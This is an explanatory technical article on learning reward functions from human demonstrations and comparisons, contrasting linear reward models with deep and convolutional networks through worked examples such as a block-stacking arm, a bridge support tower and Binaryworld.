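# Linear and deep reward models: how capacity limits what can be learned from human feedback

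## How a reward function is learned from human choices

A reward model is a function that scores something an AI system has done, such as a move of a robot arm, a stretch of play in a video game or an answer to a question. Developers fit the function to data from people, then train the system to maximise the score. They do this when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. When the data are people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising behaviour against that model while limiting how far the behaviour drifts from its starting point.

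Reward models differ in how complicated a goal they can express. The simplest is a weighted sum of a few measured properties, and the largest are language models with billions of parameters. A model that is too simple will leave out something people care about. If a model is so flexible that many different reward functions would fit the data, it may learn to reward something people don't care about.

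### States, actions and rewards

For example, a person might want a robot arm to build a low wall along one row of a four-by-four grid marked on a table. The arm has a steady supply of identical blocks. The state is the number of blocks on each of the sixteen squares, and an action is the choice of a square for the next block. The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, and the outcome of an action may too, because blocks sometimes topple.

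A Markov decision process puts these pieces together. In the standard definition, which Arora and Doshi (2018) give in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The discounted return adds those numbers up, counting later ones for less:

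$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If three placements each earn a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

A feature is a measurable property of a state, action or output. For the arm, one feature could equal 1 when a block lands on the chosen row and 0 otherwise, and a second could equal 1 when a block topples. A designer can pick features by hand, as here, or a network can compute its own.

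The same scheme covers text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The transition simply adds the new token to the end of the text. No formula measures how good an answer is, so the reward has to come from data.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

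People can supply the data by demonstrating what they want. For example, someone guides a robot arm through building a few walls, and the recorded states and actions become the training set. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that best explains such behaviour, usually by assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its expected feature counts, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates. An algorithm guesses some weights, finds a good policy for them, and compares that policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's. If the person put 2.8 blocks on the row in an average demonstration and the policy averages 1.5, the algorithm raises the weight on that feature. It repeats the process until the counts match.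 Arora and Doshi cite a helicopter controller for which researchers learned a pilot's preferences over 24 features in this general way.

An arm trained to copy the recorded actions needs no reward function, but one mistake takes it into a state that no demonstration covered, where another mistake is more likely. Sun and van der Schaar quote a bound under which the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. A reward function can still score actions in an unfamiliar state, though not necessarily correctly.

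Comparisons are easier for people to give. The person watches two short clips of the arm at work and says which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise a behaviour that they could not perform. The team used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that task by hand. They also found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

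### From a comparison to a loss

A choice between two clips is not a number, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B to depend only on the difference between their returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for each block on the row. In clip A the arm puts three blocks there, and in clip B it puts two there and one elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards within a clip without discounting, so the returns are 3 and 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' Elo scores gives the chance that one beats the other.

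Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, usually by lowering the total cross-entropy loss over all comparisons. For a single comparison, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. A tie counts as half a choice for each option.

| Return of A minus return of B | Chance that A is preferred | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
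|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss penalizes confident errors heavily, which keeps the scores from spreading apart without limit when people disagree. If 73 people out of 100 pick A, the loss is lowest when A's score is very close to 1 point higher than B's. Annotators also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the difference in scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the predicted 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

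People may not judge clips by summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet, so it has incurred no penalty. In the other, it escapes with a scrape and incurs a small penalty. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. It predicted human choices better in a grid-world delivery task, but it assumes that the judge can tell good decisions from bad ones. Most later work still uses summed reward. If people choose on some other basis, the error is in the model of how they choose, and a more flexible reward function won't reliably correct it.

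### Three kinds of reward model

The same loss works for any form of reward function. The simplest is a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features. For example, a weight of 1 on blocks put on the row and −2 on blocks knocked over would reward placing blocks but penalize knocking them over twice as strongly. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that with a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on the difference between the two clips' features. This model is quick to fit, and its weights are easy to interpret.

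A convolutional network takes the raw grid or image as input and learns small filters that it applies at every position. For the arm, the input could be the sixteen block counts laid out as a square, with no list of named features. Christiano and colleagues used one for Atari games. It took in four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, passed them through four convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a further layer of 64 units, and output a single number, the reward.

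For text, developers usually start with a language model already trained to predict words. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common design, in which a small linear layer, called the head, takes the model's internal representation at the last token of an answer and produces one score. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and the loss is the one above with scores in place of returns. The score is again a weighted sum of features, but these features are learned and number in the thousands. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 12,288 for GPT-3. Training normally adjusts the layers beneath the head as well as the head itself, so the features also change to fit the comparisons.

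### Capacity and realisability

A model's capacity is the range of reward functions it can represent across all settings of its parameters. The true reward, the function that expresses what the person wants, is realisable for a model if some setting reproduces it exactly. If no setting does, some error remains even with unlimited data.

A model's capacity can't be determined from its number of parameters alone. A network that passes ten features through a layer of 64 units to a single output, with no nonlinear step, has 10 × 64 + 64 = 704 weights. Its two layers multiply out to ten numbers, one for each feature, so it can represent only weighted sums of the features. A weighted sum of the same ten features plus the product of the first two has just 11 weights. It can represent everything the 704-weight network can, and also rewards in which one feature matters only when another is present.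 Even a single parameter can give a model high capacity. If the values of x are suitably spaced, then for any pattern of plus and minus signs, some ω makes sin(ωx) produce it.

Realisability depends on the features as much as on the model. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, every true reward was a second-degree polynomial of the inputs. A weighted sum of the raw inputs cannot reproduce a squared term, but a weighted sum that also includes their squares and products can reproduce the reward exactly. The team noted that a simpler approach would have worked for these tasks, but chose a network with two layers of 64 units so that the same design would also serve for goals like the backflip. That network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate a quadratic, however closely. The true reward is therefore realisable for the weighted sum with added features but not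 for the network, because a more flexible model does not always include every function that a simpler one can represent.

### What the data leave open

Even a realisable reward may not be recoverable, because different rewards can predict identical choices. Adding 5 to the reward of every placement in the example gives clip A a return of 18 and clip B a return of 17. The difference is still 1, so the predicted probability of choosing A is still 73%. If the two clips in each comparison have the same length, the constant can't be learned from any number of comparisons.

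Adding a constant to the reward at every step is often harmless, because it doesn't change which policy is best when all episodes last equally long. It can change the best policy when the agent's choices affect episode length. Suppose each block placement has a reward of −1 and the episode ends once the wall is complete. The best policy finishes as fast as it can. If 2 is added to every step, each placement has a reward of 1, and the best policy is to keep stacking blocks elsewhere and never close the last gap. Both rewards fit equal-length comparisons equally well. Knox and colleagues describe this reversal in a grid world and report that it badly damaged policies in their own experiments. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for a related reason, which is that the moment an episode ends can itself reveal the goal.

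In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined about a reward function even with infinite data. Demonstrations leave a great deal undetermined. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal. Comparisons of whole episodes cannot detect potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, so that the bonuses cancel over the episode. Potential shaping does not change the best policy in the environment where the reward was learned.

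Noise in people's answers makes it possible to learn the distances between returns as well as their order. If people always picked the clip with the higher return, their choices would reveal only the order. Knox and colleagues give an example in which the order is not enough to determine the better action. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5. Changing the 11 to a 9 lowers the average to −0.5 and makes the safe action better, although the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same. Bradley–Terry noise reveals the distances because people disagree more when the returns are closer. Skalse and colleagues show that, with this noise and comparisons between fragments of every length, the data determine the reward of every possible transition. The result requires people's errors to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which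 Skalse and colleagues concede is unlikely in real data.

### Fitting first, maximising second

The second stage trains a policy to maximise the fitted reward. As the policy improves, it produces behaviours that were not among those people compared. Suppose people compared towers of one, two and three blocks and always preferred the taller. A reward equal to height predicts every held-out comparison of such towers correctly, but an arm trained to maximise that reward then builds a tower of ten blocks, which falls over.

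Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version in the game of Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The fitted reward captured only part of the true one, and in some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They addressed this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the policy changed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the resulting loop in four phases: the current policy generates behaviour, a person or a program compares pieces of it, the reward model is refitted, and the policy trains on the new reward. Language-model developers more often fit the reward once and add a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

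A reward model can predict human choices accurately and still produce a poor policy. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is an average over behaviours like those in the training data. Maximising the learned reward favours the behaviours with the highest scores, including some whose scores are too high. Taking this maximisation too far is called overoptimisation.

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues examined whether reward models that score well on a test are also better for choosing answers and training policies. On most of the test's questions, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then trained policies against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies,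 but results were similar for test scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models. All 17 runs started from the same model with 8 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other set-ups. The difference between the two results makes sense because training changes the model that produces the answers, while choosing among 16 answers does not.

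The direct way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and score that policy by the true reward. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring the gap in true value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, rather than comparing the reward functions themselves, because similar rewards can lead to very different behaviour. This requires access to the true reward, so experimenters use synthetic feedback, in which a program answers the comparisons according to the true reward in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues ran their tasks with both human and synthetic feedback. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train policies nearly as good as those trained directly on the true reward.

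## Linear rewards and interactions between features

For a state s described by k features, a linear reward is

$$r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

where φ(s) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the state. "Linear" refers only to how the model combines them. A feature carries the same weight in every state, whatever values the other features have. This restriction makes linear rewards easy to fit and analyse, but it also rules out some quite ordinary preferences.

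### Returns as weighted totals

The expected return of a policy π is the same weighted sum of its feature totals because the weights, which never change, factor out of the sum over time:

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

The vector μ(π) holds these expected totals, called the policy's feature expectations. If an arm's totals are 2.8 for blocks on the row and 0.5 for toppled blocks, weights of 1 and −2 give it a return of 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8. Two policies with the same totals have the same return under every choice of weights, even if one topples blocks only near the wall and the other only far from it.

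Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a guarantee on this fact. Suppose an expert demonstrates a task, and a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. If the expert's weight vector has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \le \varepsilon$$

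The learner therefore performs almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, without identifying that reward. This holds even though many different rewards would explain the same demonstrations.

In each round, the learner picks the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and it stops when that margin falls to ε. Some mixture of the policies found then has nearly the same feature totals as the expert. The agent can follow that mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each episode.

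Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations. With k features scaled between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

This comes to about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, an ε of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return) and a δ of 5%. The bound covers the worst case, and the experiments needed far less data. In a driving simulator, the algorithm imitated a person's driving style from two minutes of demonstration. No true reward existed for this task, so Abbeel and Ng judged the imitation by eye and by comparing feature expectations. For example, when the person tried to hit other cars, the feature expectation for collisions was 0.117 for the person and 0.133 for the learned policy.

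### Fitting and reading the weights

A linear reward is also easy to fit to comparisons. If Δ is the feature totals of the chosen clip minus those of the rejected clip, the Bradley–Terry loss is ln(1 + e^(−w·Δ)). This loss is convex in the weights w, and so is its sum over all comparisons. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck at weights that are only locally optimal, which isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

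People can read the fitted weights too. The driving simulator had 15 features, of which five described the car's position across the road and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The person at the controls demonstrated several styles, some of them deliberately terrible. These are some of the weights that the algorithm used:

| Style demonstrated | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
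|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Keep to the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The signs of the weights mostly match what the driver was doing. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, because the algorithm matches feature totals and many weight vectors can lead to the same totals.

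The third style also shows that a linear reward can produce behaviour that depends on context. The car stays in the right lane when the lane is clear and swerves off the road when another car is in the way, although the weights never change. Context affects the behaviour through planning, since staying in the lane leads to a collision only when there is a car ahead. Differences in how a person acts across situations are therefore not enough to show that the person's reward has interacting features.

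### What counts as an interaction

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the level of the other. For a reward r(x, y), this means that for some values

$$r(x', y') - r(x, y') \ne r(x', y) - r(x, y)$$

If the two sides are equal for all values, the reward is a sum of a function of x and a function of y. For any reference point (x₀, y₀), the effect of moving from x₀ to x is then the same at y as at y₀, so r(x, y) = r(x, y₀) + r(x₀, y) − r(x₀, y₀), and no term involves both variables. With more than two features, the same test applies to each pair while the others stay fixed.

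A reward can be nonlinear in one feature without that feature interacting with any other. For example, a person may value the first three blocks of a tower and dislike every block after that, whatever else is on the table. A linear model can represent this reward if it has one extra feature, such as the number of blocks above three.

In utility theory, a person's utility is a sum of functions of one feature each exactly when the features are additively independent. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) states this standard result and defines features as additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature, considered by itself, the same probabilities.

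In their example, being both healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. Wealth adds 3 for a healthy person but only 1 for an unhealthy one, so the two features interact. One lottery makes all four combinations equally likely, and a second gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither. Each offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but their expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, so the person prefers the second. A weighted sum of the two features can't represent this preference because it gives both lotteries the same expected utility.

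The same limitation applies to policies. A policy's feature expectations measure how much of each feature it accumulates, but not which features occur together. If the four utilities are yearly rewards without discounting, a plan with a year of both health and wealth followed by a year of neither has a return of 5. A plan with a year of health alone followed by a year of wealth alone has a return of 3. Each plan contains one year of health and one of wealth, so every linear reward on these two features gives both plans the same return.

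Taking logarithms can remove some interactions, but only for choices between certain outcomes, not lotteries. Adding 1 to each utility changes no preference between lotteries and gives the values 6, 3, 2 and 1. These are the products of a health factor (3 if healthy, 1 if not) and a wealth factor (2 if wealthy, 1 if not). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and it preserves the order of the outcomes. Someone choosing among the four outcomes could therefore score each one by adding ln 3 for health and ln 2 for wealth, and would always choose correctly.

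Over two years this stops working. The first plan now earns 6 + 1 = 7 and the second 3 + 2 = 5, but the logarithms add up to ln 6 for both. Adding logarithms ranks plans by the product of their yearly rewards instead of the sum, so a transformation that preserves the order of single outcomes can change the order of returns.

*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes a form of utility between a plain sum over features and an unrestricted function. It adds up functions of small, possibly overlapping groups of features. If wine interacts with the main course and neither interacts with the table's location, one function can cover the wine and main course and another the location. Keeping the groups small saves many parameters. With ten yes-or-no features, a model limited to pairs has at most 45 interaction terms, while an unrestricted model has 1,013,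 one for each product of two or more features.

### A support tower that helps only on slippery blocks

In the health and wealth example, wealth is always good, and health affects only how good it is. A feature can also switch between good and bad depending on another feature. Suppose a robot arm builds a bridge from blocks, and a person compares designs with and without a support tower under the span. The tower is useful if the blocks are slippery, because the span would slide apart without it, but it wastes blocks if they grip well enough for the span to stay up unaided. Researchers have also compared linear and convolutional rewards on a real bridge-building task.

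Let t be 1 if there is a tower and 0 if not, and let f be 1 for high friction and 0 for low. A linear reward is r = w_t t + w_f f. The person makes two comparisons:

- At low friction the person prefers the tower. The design with the tower scores w_t and the one without scores 0, so w_t must be positive.
- At high friction the person prefers no tower. The design with the tower scores w_t + w_f and the one without scores w_f, so w_t must be negative.

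The weight on friction drops out, because both designs in a comparison have the same friction. No value of w_t satisfies both conditions. If the data contain equal numbers of the two comparisons, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+e^{-w_t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+e^{w_t})$$

which is lowest at w_t = 0. The fitted model then gives each design a 50% chance in every comparison, which is no better than tossing a coin. The person has answered perfectly consistently, and further comparisons of the same kind won't help.

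An unbalanced data set hides the problem. If 70% of the comparisons are at low friction, the best weight is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the model always gives the tower the higher reward. It is therefore right in every low-friction comparison and wrong in every high-friction one. A developer could easily mistake the resulting 70% accuracy for the effect of somewhat noisy annotators.

Adding the product tf as a feature fixes the model. The reward becomes r = w_t t + w_f f + w_tf tf, so the tower adds w_t at low friction and w_t + w_tf at high friction. If w_t = 2 and w_tf = −4, these values are 2 and −2, and the model gives an 88% probability to the person's choice in both cases. Fitting the weights is still a convex problem because the product is just another feature. But the designer has to suspect that friction changes the tower's value, or else include many products and collect enough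 data to tell which ones matter.

### Putting the nonlinearity in the features

The best argument for linear rewards is that a designer can choose features that already contain whatever nonlinearity the task needs. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell did this by writing the reward over a large state space as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state. The value of any policy is then linear in the weights too, so linear programming can find them efficiently. Ng and Russell recognised that some rewards can't be written this way. As Skanda Vaidyanath explains in the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they let the fitted reward violate some of the conditions that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, but penalised it for doing so.

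*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives the most developed recent version of the argument. A designer lists everything that seems desirable in a task and keeps asking why each item matters, until the list contains only fundamental objectives. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and construction reduces to saving time, while avoiding tolls reduces to saving money. The designer then picks measurable outcomes for these objectives, such as duration in seconds and cost in dollars, and a person's comparisons set the weights.

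In the tower example, the person wants a bridge that stands and uses few blocks, and values the tower only as a means to that. Suppose a standing bridge adds 10 to the reward, each block of the tower subtracts 1, and a tower takes three blocks. At low friction, the design with a tower scores 10 − 3 = 7, while the one without falls down and scores 0. At high friction, the tower design still scores 7, but the one without now stands and scores 10. A linear reward with two constant weights therefore reproduces both of the person's choices: the tower at low friction and no tower at high friction. The interaction between friction and the tower comes from the physics of the blocks, so the reward no longer has to represent it once the features describe results instead of means. This requires a way to measure whether the bridge stands, or to predict it if the reward has to score a design before anyone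 builds it.

Some interactions remain even if the designer keeps asking why people have a preference. A diner who likes red wine with beef and white wine with fish may have no deeper objective that colour and dish contribute to separately, apart from something like "a good match", which is itself an interaction feature. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* gives wine and the main course as a well-known example of such a preference. Its analysis then assumes that preferences over one feature never reverse when the level of another changes, on the grounds that this is true of most decision problems. Nobody has counted how often such reversals occur, and their frequency surely depends on how good the features are.

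Shi and Knox report no experiments. In their method, each comparison restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin, and the method picks its next question so that the plane cuts the remaining region roughly in half. This requires few questions, and Shi and Knox claim as an advantage that the answers can never conflict. That is true whatever the person values, because either answer leaves some weights possible. If tower and friction were the reward terms, one question about adding a tower would determine the sign of its weight. The method would have no reason to ask the same question again at the other friction level, so it would never detect the contradiction. A set of answers without conflicts is therefore no evidence that a weighted sum fits the person. A designer could check the fit by repeating a few questions with the other features changed.

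### How well sums predict judgement

Psychologists came to a similar view of features and weights decades ago. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies in which people predicted an outcome from a list of numbers and researchers fitted a linear model to their predictions. The models approximated people's predictions well and usually predicted the outcome better than the people did. In one study, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average, compared with 0.50 for linear models fitted to their predictions and 0.60 for an equally weighted sum of the standardised measures.

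Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant features but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the doctors' coded features did.

How the features are coded can determine whether a linear model succeeds. Researchers asked 43 bank loan officers to predict bankruptcies from five financial ratios, and 77% of the officers outperformed the linear models of their own judgements. Several ratios had very skewed distributions. When another researcher rescaled them and refitted the linear models, 72% of the models outperformed the officers.

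According to Dawes, a sum of features works only if each feature is conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value predicts a better outcome whatever the other features are. Features can interact under this condition, as long as the interactions never reverse a feature's effect. In one experiment, researchers gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k measured its size, eccentricity and greyness. This formula consists entirely of interactions, yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated at 0.97 with the true values.

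Some algebra shows why the sum did so well. Write each feature as its average m plus a deviation, so that i = m + a, j = m + b and k = m + c. Then

$$ij + jk + ik = 3m^2 + 2m(a+b+c) + (ab+bc+ac)$$

The middle term is linear and the last term holds the interactions. If the three features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the linear term accounts for 12/13 of the variance, or 92%. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, m is zero, so the linear term vanishes and the best weighted sum explains none of the variance, even though the formula is the same. Raising i always helps when the features range from 0 to 1, but when they range from −1 to 1 it hurts whenever j + k is negative. A linear model can usually approximate interactions that change only the size of an effect, but it does badly with those that change the sign.

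These findings are weaker support for linear rewards than they may seem. The studies had an outside criterion, such as grades or survival, and judged by it, a person's departures from a simple sum were mostly mistakes. In reward learning, the person's preferences are the criterion, so those departures may be what the model should learn. A correlation also measures a model's average fit to existing cases, while training a policy on a reward pushes it toward the cases with the highest scores. A sum that works for ordinary ellipses could be badly wrong about extreme ones.

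### Binaryworld

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised a test called Binaryworld, in which any single feature is a poor predictor of the reward. Each cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. A cell's features are the nine colours in the three-by-three block centred on it, coded as 1 for blue and 0 for red. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

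Take the positive and negative rewards to be +1 and −1, and let the colours be independent and equally likely. Of the 512 possible patterns, 126 have four blue cells and 126 have five, so the average reward is zero. Every cell plays the same role, so the best linear fit gives all nine the same weight and depends only on the number of blue cells, N. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the reward with N divided by the variance of N:

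$$\frac{(126\times 4 - 126\times 5)/512}{9/4} = \frac{-0.246}{2.25} = -0.109$$

The fitted reward is 0.492 − 0.109N, and it explains 5.5% of the variance in the true reward.

| Blue cells | Share of patterns | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 16.4% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 24.6% | +1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 24.6% | −1 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 16.4% | 0 | −0.16 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0 | −0.49 |

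The fit has the right sign for both four and five blue cells. Given random pairs of cells with different true rewards, it ranks the better one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But its predicted reward is highest where no cell is blue, so an agent that maximises it will go to the reddest part of the map and get no true reward there. Patterns with fewer blue cells do tend to be slightly better, but the fit extends this tendency to patterns where it doesn't hold.

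Abbeel and Ng showed that when the true reward is not quite linear, feature matching loses at most an amount proportional to the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the weighted sum of features. This guarantee doesn't help in Binaryworld, because every choice of weights leaves a gap of at least 0.9 in some state, and the reward never goes above 1.

Adding the products of pairs fixed the tower model but doesn't help this one. Including the products of all 36 pairs of cells leaves the explained variance at 5.5%. This is because swapping every colour turns four blue cells into five and so reverses the sign of the reward, but it doesn't change whether two given cells match, which is the only new information in their product. Adding all 84 products of three cells raises the explained variance to 14.8%. Only the product of all nine cells can capture 49% of the variance.

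If one feature instead equals 1 when exactly four cells are blue and another equals 1 when exactly five are, a linear model with weights of +1 and −1 reproduces the reward exactly. The model is a weighted sum in both cases, but it explains 5.5% of the variance with the original features and all of it with the new ones. Whether a linear reward is too simple therefore depends on its features.

A designer who can write down the feature "exactly four blue cells" has nearly written down the reward already. Abbeel and Ng mention that a designer without such insight can give every state and action its own feature, so that a weighted sum can represent any reward. In Binaryworld, one feature for each of the 512 patterns would be enough. But data about one pattern would then give no information about any other, and with δ at 5%, their formula requires about 96 times as many demonstrations for 512 features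 as for nine. In tests by Wulfmeier and colleagues, a deep network learned the rule from the nine colours without being given the number of blue cells.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The interactions so far are between features of the same state or the same finished design. A reward can also depend on what happened earlier, which products of current features cannot represent. Suppose a person wants the arm to inspect its wall once during an episode and sees no point in a second inspection. If the state contains only the sixteen block counts, both inspections can occur in the same state with the same action. Any function of state and action, whether a weighted sum or a deep network, must then give them the same reward.

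One remedy is to add a variable h to the state that is 1 if the arm has already inspected the wall and 0 if not. If a is 1 when the arm inspects now and 0 otherwise, the reward is a(1 − h), or a − ah. The dependence on the past is now an interaction between two current features, which a linear reward can represent if the product ah is included as a feature. Another option is to score whole episodes instead of single steps, as Shi and Knox do with outcomes like the duration of a trip. A feature that is 1 if the episode contained at least one inspection then needs no product, but the reward is no longer a sum over steps, a property many training algorithms rely on.

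## How deep reward networks represent interactions

A deep reward network can represent interactions that its designers didn't supply as features, because its hidden layers compute new features from the input.

### Two hidden units for the tower

In the tower example, t is 1 if a bridge design has a support tower, f is 1 if its blocks have high friction, and the person wants a tower only at low friction. A typical hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a unit is known as a rectified linear unit, and two of them can represent this preference:

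$$h_{low} = \max(0,\; t - f) \qquad h_{high} = \max(0,\; t + f - 1)$$

$$r = 2h_{low} - 2h_{high}$$

| Design | h_low | h_high | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tower, low friction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower, low friction | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No tower, high friction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower, high friction | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The unit h_low computes "tower and low friction", and h_high computes "tower and high friction". Adding a tower raises the reward by 2 at low friction and lowers it by 2 at high friction, as in the linear model with the product tf as a feature. The interaction depends on replacing negative totals with zero. Without that step, the reward would be 2(t − f) − 2(t + f − 1) = 2 − 4f, which does not depend on t.

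If friction f can take any value between 0 and 1, adding a tower changes the reward by 2 − 4f, which is positive when f is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. The product model gives the same rewards in this range, so comparisons between designs within it cannot distinguish the two models. Outside this range, the models differ. At f = 2, the network gives a design without a tower a reward of −2, while the product model gives it 0.

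Learning the hidden units makes the loss non-convex. Swapping the two units, along with their output weights, leaves the reward unchanged, so the loss is still 0.13 per comparison. Halfway between the original setting and the swapped one, both output weights are zero, every design scores 0, and the loss is 0.69. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. Gradient descent can therefore finish in different places depending on where it starts.

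A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs if it has enough units. Wulfmeier and colleagues favour deeper networks because they often need far fewer units, since later layers can reuse what earlier ones have computed.

### From a grid to a reward

A convolutional network applies hidden units like these at every position of a grid. Suppose the arm's four-by-four grid can hold towers and slippery blocks, and a tower is worth building only if more than two of the eight squares around it hold slippery blocks. The input is a stack of grids called channels, including one that is 1 wherever there is a tower and another that is 1 wherever there is a slippery block.

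A three-by-three filter has nine weights for each channel, plus a constant. One filter can have a weight of 8 on the central square of the tower channel, a weight of 1 on each of the eight surrounding squares of the slippery channel, and a constant of −8. Over a tower with n slippery neighbours, the total is 8 + n − 8 = n. Over a square without a tower, it is n − 8, which is never positive, so the output is zero. A second filter copies the tower channel. If the last layer subtracts twice the copy from the output of the first filter, the reward is n − 2 for a tower and 0 for every other square. Squares at the edge have fewer than eight neighbours, so the network surrounds the grid with zeros, and the missing neighbours count as not slippery.

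This network has 41 parameters, including a constant in the last layer. It would have 1,104 if each of the sixteen squares had its own two hidden units, connected to all 32 inputs. Because the squares share weights, a comparison involving a tower in one corner also changes the predicted value of towers everywhere.

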